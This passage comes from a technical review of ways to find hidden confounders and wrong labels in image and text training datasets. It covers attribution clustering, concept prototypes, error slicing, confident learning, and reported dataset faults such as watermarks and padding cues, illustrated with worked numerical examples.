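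The score also measures only how distinct a cluster is, and a distinct cluster can be legitimate. A network that recognises some kingfishers by the beak and others by the folded blue wings has two separate strategies, both good. In the ImageNet class "swimming trunks", the suspicious cluster ranked only third, so checking only the top cluster would have missed it, and automatically deleting the top cluster would have removed the wrong pictures. Someone has to look at the pictures and maps together and decide whether the shared feature belongs to the label, which may be hard even for a person in cases like the riding hurdles.

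### A harder test with known answers

Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study is the most thorough outside test of SpRAy. Correction methods such as class artifact compensation require knowing which pictures contain a confounder, so Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could identify them. They used nine datasets with two classes each. Eight of these had 1,000 pictures and a confounder that they had linked very strongly to the label. In the "symmetric" versions, 98% of one class and 2% of the other had the confounder, so only ten pictures in each class broke the pattern. In the "asymmetric" versions, half of one class and 2% of the other had it.

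| Task | Confounder | What SpRAy achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | Nearly perfect labels in both versions |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | Labels for one version of two, poor for the rare groups |
| Blond or not | Gender | No usable labels in either version |
| Healthy tissue or cancer | Colour cast of the hospital's pictures | Usable labels for one version of two |
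| Immature or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 63% to 97% of labels correct, depending on the group |

The watermark result is the most surprising, because a mark in a corner is the standard example for this method. In the symmetric version, ten of the 500 faces that were not smiling had a strong watermark. SpRAy put 30 faces in the strong-watermark group, and six of them (20%) belonged there. Delzer and Bender point out that their watermark was harder to detect than most, because every picture had one and only its opacity varied. They also suspect that ten pictures may be too few, and too different from one another, to form a recognisable pattern.

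A group that is 80% wrong is close to useless as labels for an automatic correction, but it is quite good as a list for a person to check. Someone who looks through its 30 pictures will find six of the ten, while 30 pictures drawn at random from the class would contain fewer than one on average.

But rarity can't be the whole explanation. In the asymmetric tissue pictures, the healthy class was split evenly between two colour casts, with 250 pictures each. SpRAy's labels for these two groups were only 71% and 65% correct, where guessing would give 50%. The colour cast is a simple feature but often a subtle one, and the maps evidently did not separate cleanly by colour cast.

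Some of the failures may still be useful to someone cleaning a dataset. In the symmetric tissue pictures, SpRAy grouped the samples by a black bar that covered part of some images, which hid the colour cast that the experimenters were looking for. But the black bar occurred only in the healthy class, so it was also a confounder, though an unplanned one. In the pictures of blond people, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender, which suggests another accidental link with the label. Delzer and Bender had no correct labels for these features, so they could not score them. Their results therefore measure whether SpRAy finds one particular confounder, and may understate how often it finds any confounder.

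A more serious problem is that they got the successful results by drawing the embeddings as two-dimensional plots and outlining the clusters by hand. Automatic clustering of the coordinates almost never gave usable labels, probably because the groups differed so much in size. Only DBSCAN, one of the four algorithms they tried, occasionally did well. One of the two plotting methods tended to break the large group into several pieces, which could mislead anyone who doesn't know how many groups to expect.

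They also had to try many settings, of which the choice of layer mattered most. For the squares, a layer in the middle of the network separated bright and dark backgrounds well, while a late layer scattered the larger group. For the other datasets, one of the last layers was usually best. They could not choose settings by how the maps looked, because maps of the faces that made sense to a person often gave poor clusters, and some ugly maps of the squares gave excellent ones.

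Delzer and Bender knew throughout which confounder they were looking for and could recognise a good plot. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would find the same clusters. That person might stop at an earlier plot that happens to divide the pictures by background colour, or see one shapeless cloud and conclude that the class is clean.

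## How do newer methods group samples by the concepts behind a decision?

SpRAy compares attribution maps position by position, so it has trouble with marks whose position varies between images. Newer methods record which concepts contributed to the network's answer, but not where they appeared in the image.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, do this by treating each channel of a layer as a concept. Layer-wise relevance propagation gives a channel a score R at every position (u, v), and the sum of these scores is its concept relevance ν:

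ν = Σ R(u, v)

Suppose a network gives two pictures a score of 10 for "kingfisher", with 4 coming from the beak and 6 from some lettering. The lettering is in the top left corner of one picture and the bottom right corner of the other. On a grid of four positions, the lettering's relevance maps are (6, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 6), which are 8.5 apart. Adding up each concept's relevance over all positions gives both pictures 4 for the beak and 6 for the lettering, so they belong in the same group.

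The sum also discards useful information. If one channel responds to all lettering, its relevance doesn't show whether the model used a watermark or the word "police" on the side of a van, though only the second is a good reason to answer "police van".

A search for faulty samples can then start from the network's features, its predictions or its mistakes, and each starting point misses different faults.

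### Features that behave unlike the rest

In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) start from the features a model has learned, and at first they need no data. They assume that an out-of-place feature, such as a watermark detector among detectors of fur, wheels and beaks, responds to different pictures than the others do. For each feature, they generate a few synthetic pictures by adjusting noise step by step until it activates the feature as strongly as possible. They then measure how the other features respond to those pictures.

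Say a "fur" feature and a "whiskers" feature respond with (4, 3) on average to the fur pictures, and with (3, 4) to the whiskers pictures. The distance between the two features depends on the angle θ between these lists:

distance = √((1 − cos θ) / 2)

The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the distance is 0.14. If a watermark feature does not respond to fur and the fur feature does not respond to watermarks, the lists are (4, 0) and (0, 4), the cosine is 0 and the distance is 0.71. A variant compares the responses of the whole layer instead of only the two features. A standard outlier detector then finds features that are unusually far from their neighbours.

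Bykov and colleagues tested the distance by training a network on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then using five outlier detectors to pick out the ten digit outputs from the distances alone. With synthetic pictures, the two-feature distance reached an average area under the curve of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for plain correlation between activations and 0.76 for the whole-layer variant. With the detector they went on to use, the whole-layer variant scored 0.87 and correlation scored 0.53. The test was probably easy, since white digits on black look nothing like photographs, and one of the detectors got a perfect score with plain correlation.

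They then applied the whole-layer variant to three widely used ImageNet networks, flagging about 1% of the features in one late layer of each. Of the 29 flagged features, six appeared to detect Chinese characters, which occur in ImageNet as watermarks. To check the one in ResNet18, they stamped random characters on pictures and compared these with the unstamped originals. The feature's activation separated the two sets with an area under the curve of 0.94. They found a detector of Latin text in another network only after raising the share of flagged features from 1% to 3.5%.

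The last step is to list the training pictures that activate such a feature most strongly. Bykov and colleagues don't measure how well this step works, so it is unclear how many watermarked pictures the list would miss.

The main weakness acknowledged in the paper is that if many features respond to the watermark, none of them is unusual. The search can also flag features that are rare but legitimate. In a network trained on a much broader collection of pictures, it flagged six features. The most extreme responded to white backgrounds, and the others seemed to detect rare but natural things. A more basic problem is that many confounders are ordinary concepts. If a network recognises kingfishers by the river behind them, the feature responsible is a water detector, which is not unusual in a network that also has to recognise ducks and boats.

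### Features with names

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, make features searchable by name, so they don't have to look unusual. They take the 30 pictures that activate a feature most, crop them to the relevant part and feed them to CLIP, a model that places pictures and matching captions close together. The average of the results represents the feature. A user can then type "watermark" and find the features with the highest score:

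score = similarity to the word − similarity to an empty caption

A feature with a similarity of 0.30 to "watermark" and 0.22 to the empty caption scores 0.08. Subtracting the empty caption's similarity corrects for vague features, which may be moderately similar to every caption.

An auditor lists the valid concepts for a class, such as "curved horns" for "ox", and any spurious ones they suspect. Each feature is scored on each list by its closest match there, and its concept relevance measures how much the model's prediction of the class depends on it. The auditor has to inspect the relevant features that match neither list. In this way, Dreyer and colleagues found that a ResNet50 used features for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks to recognise oxen. An auditor can then trace such features back to the data through the pictures that activate them most.

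To test how much this matters, they used generated pictures without an ox. Real ox pictures received a higher "ox" score than generated pictures of a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person more than 98% of the time. When all three were in the same picture, this fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for over half of the generated pictures. So the network uses these concepts, but an actual ox still affects its score much more.

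The audit covered 26 other ImageNet classes, and in every one the network relied partly on spurious or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel". Because it found this problem in every class, the audit doesn't help much in deciding which classes to clean first. The concept names also depend on CLIP and on 30 pictures per feature, and they can be unreliable. In the description of the "ox" class, neuron 179 of layer 3 is labelled "long fur" in one place and "Indian person" in another, which could be a mistake or could mean that the neuron responds to both.

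### The usual ways of reaching a class

The earlier work by Dreyer and colleagues starts from predictions. They compute the concept relevances of every training picture in a class and scale them so that their absolute values add up to 1. Then they fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the pictures as several bell-shaped clouds:

p(ν) = λ₁N₁(ν) + λ₂N₂(ν) + …

Here N₁ and N₂ are the clouds, and λ₁ and λ₂ are their shares of the class. The centre of each cloud is a prototype, a typical way for the network to arrive at this class. The logarithm of p measures how ordinary a picture is for the class, and subtracting a prototype from the picture's relevances shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual.

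Suppose "kingfisher" has two prototypes, one for recognising the bird and one for recognising the watermark:

| | Beak | Blue feathers | Lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird prototype | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Watermark prototype | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| New picture | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| New picture minus bird prototype | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| New picture minus watermark prototype | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The picture's squared distance is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.26 from the bird prototype and 0.02 from the watermark prototype. If both clouds have a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, the log-likelihood is lower than at the centre by the squared distance divided by 0.02, which is 13 for the bird cloud and 1 for the watermark cloud. The picture is therefore about 160,000 times as likely under the watermark cloud. Its differences from the bird prototype explain the poor fit, since they show that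 the network relied much more on lettering and less on the beak than it does for a typical bird.

Yet this picture is not an outlier for the class. If the watermark cloud holds 20% of the pictures and the bird cloud 80%, the picture's log-likelihood is only 1.4 lower than that of a picture equally close to the bird prototype. Dreyer and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the prototypes as well as the outliers. In the ImageNet class "carton", a Chinese watermark was the most characteristic concept of the prototype.

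The same class also contained a group of cats sitting in cartons. These pictures were outliers when there were few prototypes, but got their own prototype when there were more. The user has to choose the number of prototypes, and this choice affects which samples look suspicious.

Dreyer and colleagues compared relevances with activations by pooling eight ImageNet classes from one animal family, such as eight breeds of terrier, and fitting eight prototypes. They measured how often the nearest prototype gave the correct class for a new picture, and how well the likelihood separated these classes from five others in the same family.

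| Network | Correct class, relevances | Correct class, mean activations | Outlier detection, relevances | Outlier detection, mean activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 56% | 25% | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-18 | 67% | 42% | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 71% | 36% | 0.83 | 0.60 |

Guessing would give 12.5% correct and an area of 0.5, so relevances are clearly better here, probably because they leave out what doesn't affect the answer. The prototypes' advantage over methods designed to detect foreign pictures is less consistent. On a network trained on 200 bird species, they reached an average area of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the best of three such methods. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a method that uses only the network's output scores did slightly better.

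All of these tests use pictures from other classes or datasets, and none measures how many faulty training samples the method finds. Dreyer and colleagues came across mislabelled samples, including tigers in the class "tiger cat", but there were enough tigers to form a prototype. Ten bee-eaters among 1,000 kingfishers may well be too few to form one, because the method must estimate the shape of each cloud and becomes unstable with few pictures. The bee-eaters might still show up as individual outliers, unless the network uses the same concepts to classify both birds as "kingfisher".

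### Mistakes that share a concept

The third starting point is a list of the network's mistakes. An early method, the conceptual counterfactual explanation, looks for the smallest change in concepts that would correct one mistake. If the network classifies a kingfisher on a frozen pond as a gull, the method moves the picture's activations along several concept vectors, such as "ice", "long beak" and "blue", to find a small combination of moves that changes the prediction to "kingfisher". If removing some "ice" is enough, ice is a plausible cause. One such explanation could be a coincidence, but if removing "ice" corrects 30 such mistakes, the training set probably contains too few kingfishers in winter.

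Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, search for whole groups of such mistakes, called error slices. Their method needs a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts a fixed list of concepts and then chooses the class from those predictions alone. They collect the misclassified validation pictures and score each concept by how much changing it would alter the answer:

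T = (1 − c) × D₀ + c × D₁

Here c is the predicted probability that the concept is present. D₀ and D₁ measure how much the class probabilities change after setting the concept to absent or present, respectively. Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are zero when the probabilities don't change.

Suppose the model gives "water background" a probability of 0.8 and "waterbird" a probability of 0.9. Konforti and colleagues round each concept to present or absent before the model chooses a class, so setting this one to present changes nothing and D₁ is 0. If setting it to absent lowers the probability of "waterbird" to 0.5, D₀ is 0.51 and T is 0.2 × 0.51 = 0.10. But if the model had given the water background a probability of 0.99, T would be only 0.005. The score is therefore higher for concepts the model is unsure about, and a clearly visible confounder can score close to zero even when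 it causes the mistake.

The method keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class and fits a Gaussian mixture to the predictions for those concepts on the misclassified pictures. Two extra terms in the training objective favour groups whose pictures share both the true concepts and the predicted ones. The method then uses a score of the same form as T to pick the concepts that best explain each group.

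Konforti and colleagues tested this on four datasets with known problem groups. Waterbirds, for example, shows most landbirds on land and most waterbirds on water, so the problem groups are the exceptions. They matched each known group to the most similar discovered one and measured what share of its ten most typical pictures, and of all its pictures, belonged to the known group. These are the results for models that learned concepts and classes together:

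| Dataset | Top ten, CB-SLICE | Top ten, best rival | All pictures, CB-SLICE | All pictures, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

The comparison somewhat favours CB-SLICE because it groups only misclassified pictures, which Konforti and colleagues suggest is a likely reason for its advantage. The group sizes and accuracies they report for Waterbirds imply about 95 mistakes. Of these, 38 are landbirds, 30 of them on water, and 57 are waterbirds, 16 of them on land. Sorting the mistakes by true class would therefore give shares of 79% and 28%, an average of 0.54, which is about twice the best rival's result and uses no concepts. CB-SLICE still does better, at 0.76, but its lead over this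 sorting is much smaller than its lead over the best rival.

The concept lists also included the planted faults. The Waterbirds list contained four backgrounds, and the MNIST-Sum list contained the colour red, which was the spurious cue. The results therefore show only that the method can identify which listed concept goes with a group of mistakes.

The explanations can separate two causes of error that need different remedies. In one group of digit pairs, the model got a concept wrong, reading a 3 on the right as a 2. In another, it recognised both digits as 1 but still gave the wrong sum, because it had learned from only 25 pairs of ones that were not red, compared with 225 red pairs. More examples of the rarer pairs should help with the second problem. In Waterbirds, the explanations pointed to the bird's size more than to the background. The model may rely on size, since it classified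 about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, but the scoring formula also favours uncertain concepts, which could have contributed to this result.

A search through mistakes can easily miss a confounder that also holds in the test data, because it causes few mistakes there. Some kingfishers without the watermark may be misclassified, but they share only its absence, which people are unlikely to notice. Waterbirds avoids this problem because the link between bird type and background is imperfect. Even after Konforti and colleagues had matched the validation set to the training set, it contained 155 landbirds on water and 44 waterbirds on land. Without these exceptions, the method would have had nothing to find.

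### Mistakes in text

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. The tool looks for mistakes in text classification that share a concept, without being given a list of concepts. Their example model sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science or technology. They train a sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features on the model's activations, and allow only eight features to be active for each token (a word or part of a word). An article belongs to a feature's group if any of its tokens activates that feature.

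For each feature, the tool tabulates the true and predicted labels of the articles where that feature is active. The user chooses a type of mistake, such as technology articles that the model calls business, and the tool ranks the features by the percentage of their articles that show this mistake. If a feature is active in 50 articles and ten of them show the mistake, its score is 20%.

A ranking by percentage can put rare features at the top by luck. If the model misclassified 5% of articles at random and every feature were active in just five articles, about 140 of the 6,144 features would have an error rate of 40% or more. The tool shows how often each feature is active, but users have to take this into account themselves. The ranking also treats weak activations like strong ones. One feature responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but also weakly to the word "shuttled" in an article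 unrelated to space. Kerrigan and colleagues also caution that the rankings show correlations, so a feature that often accompanies mistakes need not cause them.

Five PhD students each used the tool to explore the news model for half an hour, and rated its usability at 79 out of 100 on average. The trial had no planted faults and no other tool for comparison, so it gives little evidence of how many problems the method finds. It did show that using a model's mistakes to clean data can be difficult. Some participants found features with high error rates where the model's confusion seemed reasonable, but the tool showed only a few words around each activation, so they couldn't tell whether the model was wrong or the article was mislabelled.

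## Does concept analysis find wrong labels better than simpler checks?

No one has shown that concept analysis finds wrong labels better than simpler checks, which compare a sample's label with a trained network's output, the labels of similar samples, or a stronger model's answer. Researchers have scored several of these simpler checks on datasets with known errors. They have run few such tests on concept-based methods, and in the most careful one, ordinary probes could find the same faults.

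### Training loss

Training loss measures how badly the network's output fits the recorded label. The usual formula is

loss = −log p

where p is the probability the network gives to that label. A kingfisher with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. A bee-eater labelled "kingfisher" with p = 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, so it comes first in a list sorted by loss.

This works only until the network memorises the label. Suppose that over four passes through the data, p is 0.05, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.98 for the bee-eater, and 0.6, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.99 for a real kingfisher. The two are almost equal by the last pass, but their averages over all passes, 0.43 and 0.87, are still far apart.

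Averaging doesn't remove the other weakness, which is that a correctly labelled sample can be hard to learn. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) notes that a network can remain uncertain about such samples throughout training, as it does about mislabelled ones. The diving kingfisher would probably be high on the list too.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses predictions for samples that the network has not trained on. It splits the data into four parts, trains on three, predicts the fourth, and repeats this until every sample has a held-out prediction. The threshold for each class is the average held-out probability of that class over the samples labelled as that class.

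Say five pictures labelled "kingfisher" have kingfisher probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. The threshold for "kingfisher" is their average, 0.7. If the network is less sure about bee-eaters, the threshold for "bee-eater" might be 0.5. A sample counts as mislabelled if a class other than its own reaches its threshold and is the most probable class to do so:

| Label | Kingfisher (threshold 0.7) | Bee-eater (threshold 0.5) | Result |
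|---|---|---|---|
| Kingfisher | 0.10 | 0.55 | Flagged as a bee-eater |
| Kingfisher | 0.40 | 0.45 | Not flagged, because neither class reaches its threshold |
| Bee-eater | 0.60 | 0.35 | Not flagged, because 0.60 is low for a kingfisher |

Simply comparing the label with the most probable class would have flagged all three.

On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels changed at random, this rule found 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of its flags were correct. On ImageNet, where nobody knew the errors in advance, people checked 500 flags from a closely related rule and found a real problem in 58%. These problems included overlapping classes and pictures with several objects.

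Confident learning also groups the labels it flags, with one group for each pair of classes. The largest ImageNet group was 645 pictures labelled "projectile" that the network classified as missiles. Another group revealed that the dataset contains the class "maillot" twice. So concept methods are not the only ones that find groups of errors, though a pair of class names explains less than a shared feature would.

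### How the checks compare

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared 25 variants of these checks. Each could flag as many samples as there were wrong labels, and the score was the share of wrong labels it missed. The most reliable variant averages the probabilities over all passes and then computes a margin:

margin = log(probability of the likeliest other class) − log(probability of the label)

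A positive margin means that the network favoured another class on average.

| Share of wrong labels missed | CIFAR-10, each class mistaken for one other | CIFAR-10, errors spread over all classes | Clothing1M, real errors | Food-101N, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the last pass | 13% | 9% | 32% | 44% |
| Averaged margin | 6% | 7% | 28% | 35% |
| Confident learning | 23% | 24% | 42% | 66% |

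The margin missed fewer errors than confident learning in all four cases, even when Pickler and colleagues used confident learning's own number of flags for both methods. Confident learning normally sets this number itself, so a fixed number puts it at a disadvantage.

The larger difference is between planted and real errors. An error planted at random may label a frog "truck", which is easy to notice, whereas a real mistake is more likely to involve a sample that resembles the wrong class. A detector's score on planted errors therefore probably overstates how well it will do on an ordinary dataset.

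### Neighbours and stronger models

Another check looks at the labels of similar samples. Reite, Kangas and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning in Remote Sensing*, used this idea to look for wrong labels in satellite pictures. Their network learned to tell the pictures apart without seeing the labels, so it could not memorise the wrong ones. The 50 nearest pictures then vote on the class, each with the weight

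weight = exp(s / 0.07)

where s is the cosine similarity of the two pictures' activations. A neighbour in exactly the same direction counts almost seven times as much as one at an angle of 30 degrees.

But the vote chose the right class for only 18% of test pictures, averaged over 60 classes, so disagreement with the vote was weak evidence that a label was wrong. Rare classes are a particular problem, because a class with 17 training pictures can't supply most of the 50 neighbours. Better features would make the vote more accurate but wouldn't solve the problem with rare classes.

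The most obvious check today is to have a strong model relabel the data. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used expert labels to judge whether language models or crowd workers were more accurate where the two disagreed. The models were right more often when they were more confident. *AutoVDC* (2025) used vision-language models to check KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, and found 39 wrong annotations in its original test set, such as a van labelled "car". Current models are much stronger, so these results probably understate how well the check works now. An advantage of this check is that the strong model need not have been trained on the labels it is checking, although its training data may include well-known benchmarks.

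### How many labels are wrong

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) ran confident learning on ten well-known datasets and showed flagged samples to five crowd workers each. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviewed all 400,000 pages of a collection of scanned documents.

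| Dataset | Contents | Year measured | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 2021 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pictures, 10 classes | 2021 | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 2021 | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 2021 | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Pictures of objects | 2021 | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2021 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 2021 | 3.90% |
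| ImageNet (validation set) | Pictures, 1,000 classes | 2021 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small pictures, 100 classes | 2021 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2021 | 10.12% |
| RVL-CDIP | Scanned documents | 2026 | About 10.5% |

The 2021 figures are lower bounds, because the workers checked only the labels that confident learning had flagged. They found that 51% of these were wrong on average, ranging from 15% for MNIST to 90% for AudioSet.

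The error rate also depends on what counts as a wrong label. The ImageNet figure includes pictures that show both objects and pictures on which the workers could not agree. A majority of workers chose the network's suggestion over the given label for 1,428 of the 50,000 pictures, or 2.9%. RVL-CDIP came without definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write criteria before counting errors. By those criteria, 1.5% of the résumé labels and 31.3% of the letter labels are wrong.

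### When the network has learned the mistake

The best reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, measured against the original labels, so the model disagrees with only 1.2% of the test labels. If about 10.5% of those labels are wrong, comparing them with the model's predictions would find at most 11% of the errors. The model would reproduce the rest, even though it did not train on the test pages.

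Duplicates explain some of this. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages have a copy or near-copy in the training set, and many of these copies presumably have the same wrong label. But a network can also learn a repeated labelling mistake as if it were a rule. In the 2021 survey, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones.

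Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the sample's true class. This assumption fails when a group of errors has a common cause. For example, if an annotator labelled nearly every bee-eater in flight as a kingfisher, a network trained on three quarters of the data will learn to classify flying bee-eaters as kingfishers. It will confidently repeat the error on the remaining quarter, so loss, margin and confident learning can all miss the group.

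Concepts could help most here. The flying bee-eaters might form their own prototype within the class "kingfisher", as the tigers did within "tiger cat" in the work of Dreyer and colleagues. A person who sees the prototype can recognise the mistake and correct the whole group, even if the network is confident in the wrong label, because they are judging the concept rather than the prediction.

A single wrong label is a harder case for concepts. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* describes networks as memorising such samples through overly specific features. A feature that fits one picture is unlikely to appear among the shared concepts, and if it does, it will be hard to name. Using activations from early in training might help. In *Improving Generalization of Deep Fault Detection Models*, Rombach, Michau and Fink (2020) flag samples before the network updates on them,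 by applying the usual interquartile rule to each sample's gradients, class by class.

Concepts can also help explain an error that a simpler check has already found. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) examined a sentiment classifier's mistakes and found that many were label errors. In one example, a sentence criticising several aspects of a film was labelled "positive". The concept explanation helped show why the classifier disagreed with the label, but the disagreement alone would have been enough to flag the sentence.

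### What the sparse probing study found

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 text datasets with yes-or-no labels and trained probes on the activations of a language model, mainly Gemma-2-9B. Ordinary probes, such as logistic regression, used the activations directly. SAE probes used the sparse autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

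Two of the datasets had faults. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one SAE feature responded to ungrammatical text. Many sentences that activated it were labelled "grammatical" but looked ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label in 25% of cases. Human speakers had disagreed with 13% of labels in an earlier check, so the models may have been too strict.

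Logistic regression exposed the same problem. Most of the sentences it called ungrammatical with the highest confidence, despite their being labelled grammatical, were in fact ungrammatical. But when Kantamneni and colleagues trained the methods on the original labels and tested them only on sentences whose labels the three models had rejected, the single feature did best, followed by a probe with 128 features, and logistic regression did considerably worse. This is probably because logistic regression can use thousands of activations to fit the annotators' mistakes, which a classifier with one feature can hardly learn.

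The single feature finds more errors only by flagging more sentences. Across all the test sentences, the three classifiers and the original labels had about the same accuracy. If 250 of 1,000 sentences have wrong labels, the original labels are right 750 times. A classifier that catches 100 of the wrong labels must then accept 650 of the correct ones to match that total, so it rejects the other 100. One that catches 150 wrong labels also rejects 150 correct ones. Half of the flags are false alarms in both cases. Ranking the sentences by confidence could do better, but the study doesn't score such a ranking.

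A further complication is that the feature and the judges' "correct" labels both come from language models, which may agree with each other about grammar where people would disagree with them.

The other faulty dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. A single feature separated them with an area under the curve of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. The feature's automatic description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", didn't mention punctuation, so someone had to look at what activated the feature. Kantamneni and colleagues then ran the logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too responded most strongly to punctuation.

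In both cases, the researchers found the fault through SAE features and used the ordinary probe only after they knew what to look for. The study therefore shows that ordinary probes can reveal these faults, but not that someone using only those probes would have noticed them. SAE features have a practical advantage here because they separate possible cues that a probe combines into one score.

Kantamneni and colleagues also flipped up to half of the training labels, and SAE probes were no more accurate than logistic regression on clean test data. This experiment tested how well the probes learn from wrong labels, but not whether they can find them.

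### The missing comparison

Other recent work comes close to this comparison but does not make it. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) takes the activations of a network trained on faulty labels, reduces them to fewer dimensions, fits a Gaussian model and flags outliers. It reports finding more of the wrong labels than confident learning, but it uses no named concepts. Pickler and colleagues left out methods that rely on separate feature extractors or pretrained models. Graziani and colleagues compared accuracy on the ImageNet pictures they flagged with accuracy for random directions, but not with accuracy for a list sorted by loss.

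*Measuring What Matters* (2026) trained networks to judge boards of handwritten digits after flipping up to 30% of the labels. At 30%, an ordinary network lost about twenty points of accuracy, and a concept bottleneck model lost about five. Comparing such a model's predictions with the given labels might therefore be a good way to find the wrong ones, but the experiment measured only accuracy.

A fair test would start from a dataset with carefully checked labels and plant three kinds of error. It would change some labels at random, some only between two similar classes, and some only for samples with a particular concept, such as bee-eaters in flight. In preference data, it would swap the chosen and rejected responses instead. Every detector would flag the same number of samples, and the detectors would include the averaged margin, confident learning, a neighbour vote, a strong current model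 and at least one concept method.

The averaged margin would probably do well on the random errors, and concept analysis would be most likely to do well on the errors that share a cause. The score should include the time people spend checking, since checking one prototype might settle 200 labels. The comparison should also include an outlier detector that uses the same activations without concepts, because a good result for the concept method might come from the activations alone.

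## What hidden faults have been found in image and medical datasets?

Researchers have found copyright tags, near-duplicates and misleading backgrounds in widely used photograph datasets, and band-aids, rulers and traces left by the camera in medical ones. The evidence is strongest where someone added or removed the suspected cue and the model's prediction changed. Many other findings rest on a person's judgement of what a group of images had in common.

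### The tag on the horses

SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps, exposed a line of source text on about a fifth of the "horse" pictures in the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models trained on this benchmark. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of a picture, and the other was a neural network pretrained on other pictures. Both did well on the test set.

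Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered the Fisher vector model's score for "horse", while the neural network's score hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". This is unusually good evidence that the Fisher vector model relies on the tag, because the tests both removed and added it without changing the rest of the picture. But the tests used individual pictures, so they don't establish how many horses the model would miss without the tag.

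The neural network instead relied partly on padding to recognise aeroplanes. It accepts only square pictures, so the software padded the edges of the others, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the problem when they inspected attribution maps of all 20 classes by hand, and found it only with SpRAy. Searching the original photographs would not have revealed it either, because the padding isn't in them.

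### Watermarks, copies and mannequins in ImageNet

Anders and colleagues applied SpRAy to VGG-16, a common image network, and found various suspicious cues in ImageNet. They then pasted some of these onto every validation image to measure how much accuracy would fall.

| Class | Cue | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | Outlines of the puzzle pieces | Collapse |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the middle | Clear drop |
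| Stole (a kind of shawl) | Head of a mannequin | Small |
| Carton and many other classes | Small watermark in Latin letters, bottom right | Small |
| Stole | Rounded corners of the picture | Little or none |
| Garbage truck | Watermark, bottom left | Little or none |

The outline of puzzle pieces has the largest effect, but it is also the most doubtful fault, because the outline is arguably part of what "jigsaw puzzle" means. A person who saw it drawn over a photograph of a dog might also answer "jigsaw puzzle".

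The Chinese characters are a better example, since they have nothing to do with cartons. They cover the middle of the picture, which could lower any network's accuracy. But after Anders and colleagues retrained the network to ignore the characters, it did much better on the same pictures, so the characters had not simply hidden what the pictures showed.

For garbage trucks, the attribution maps highlight the watermark, yet pasting it onto other pictures changed very little. Both results can be right. Suppose a truck picture scores 9 for "garbage truck", with 2 points coming from the watermark, and 8 for "moving van". Without the watermark, the "garbage truck" score drops to 7, so the network wrongly predicts "moving van". A picture of a dog might score 12 for "dog" and 1 for "garbage truck". Adding the watermark raises the "garbage truck" score only to 3, so the network still predicts "dog".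 The paste test therefore shows that the watermark rarely makes the network classify other things as garbage trucks, but not that the network recognises garbage trucks equally well without it.

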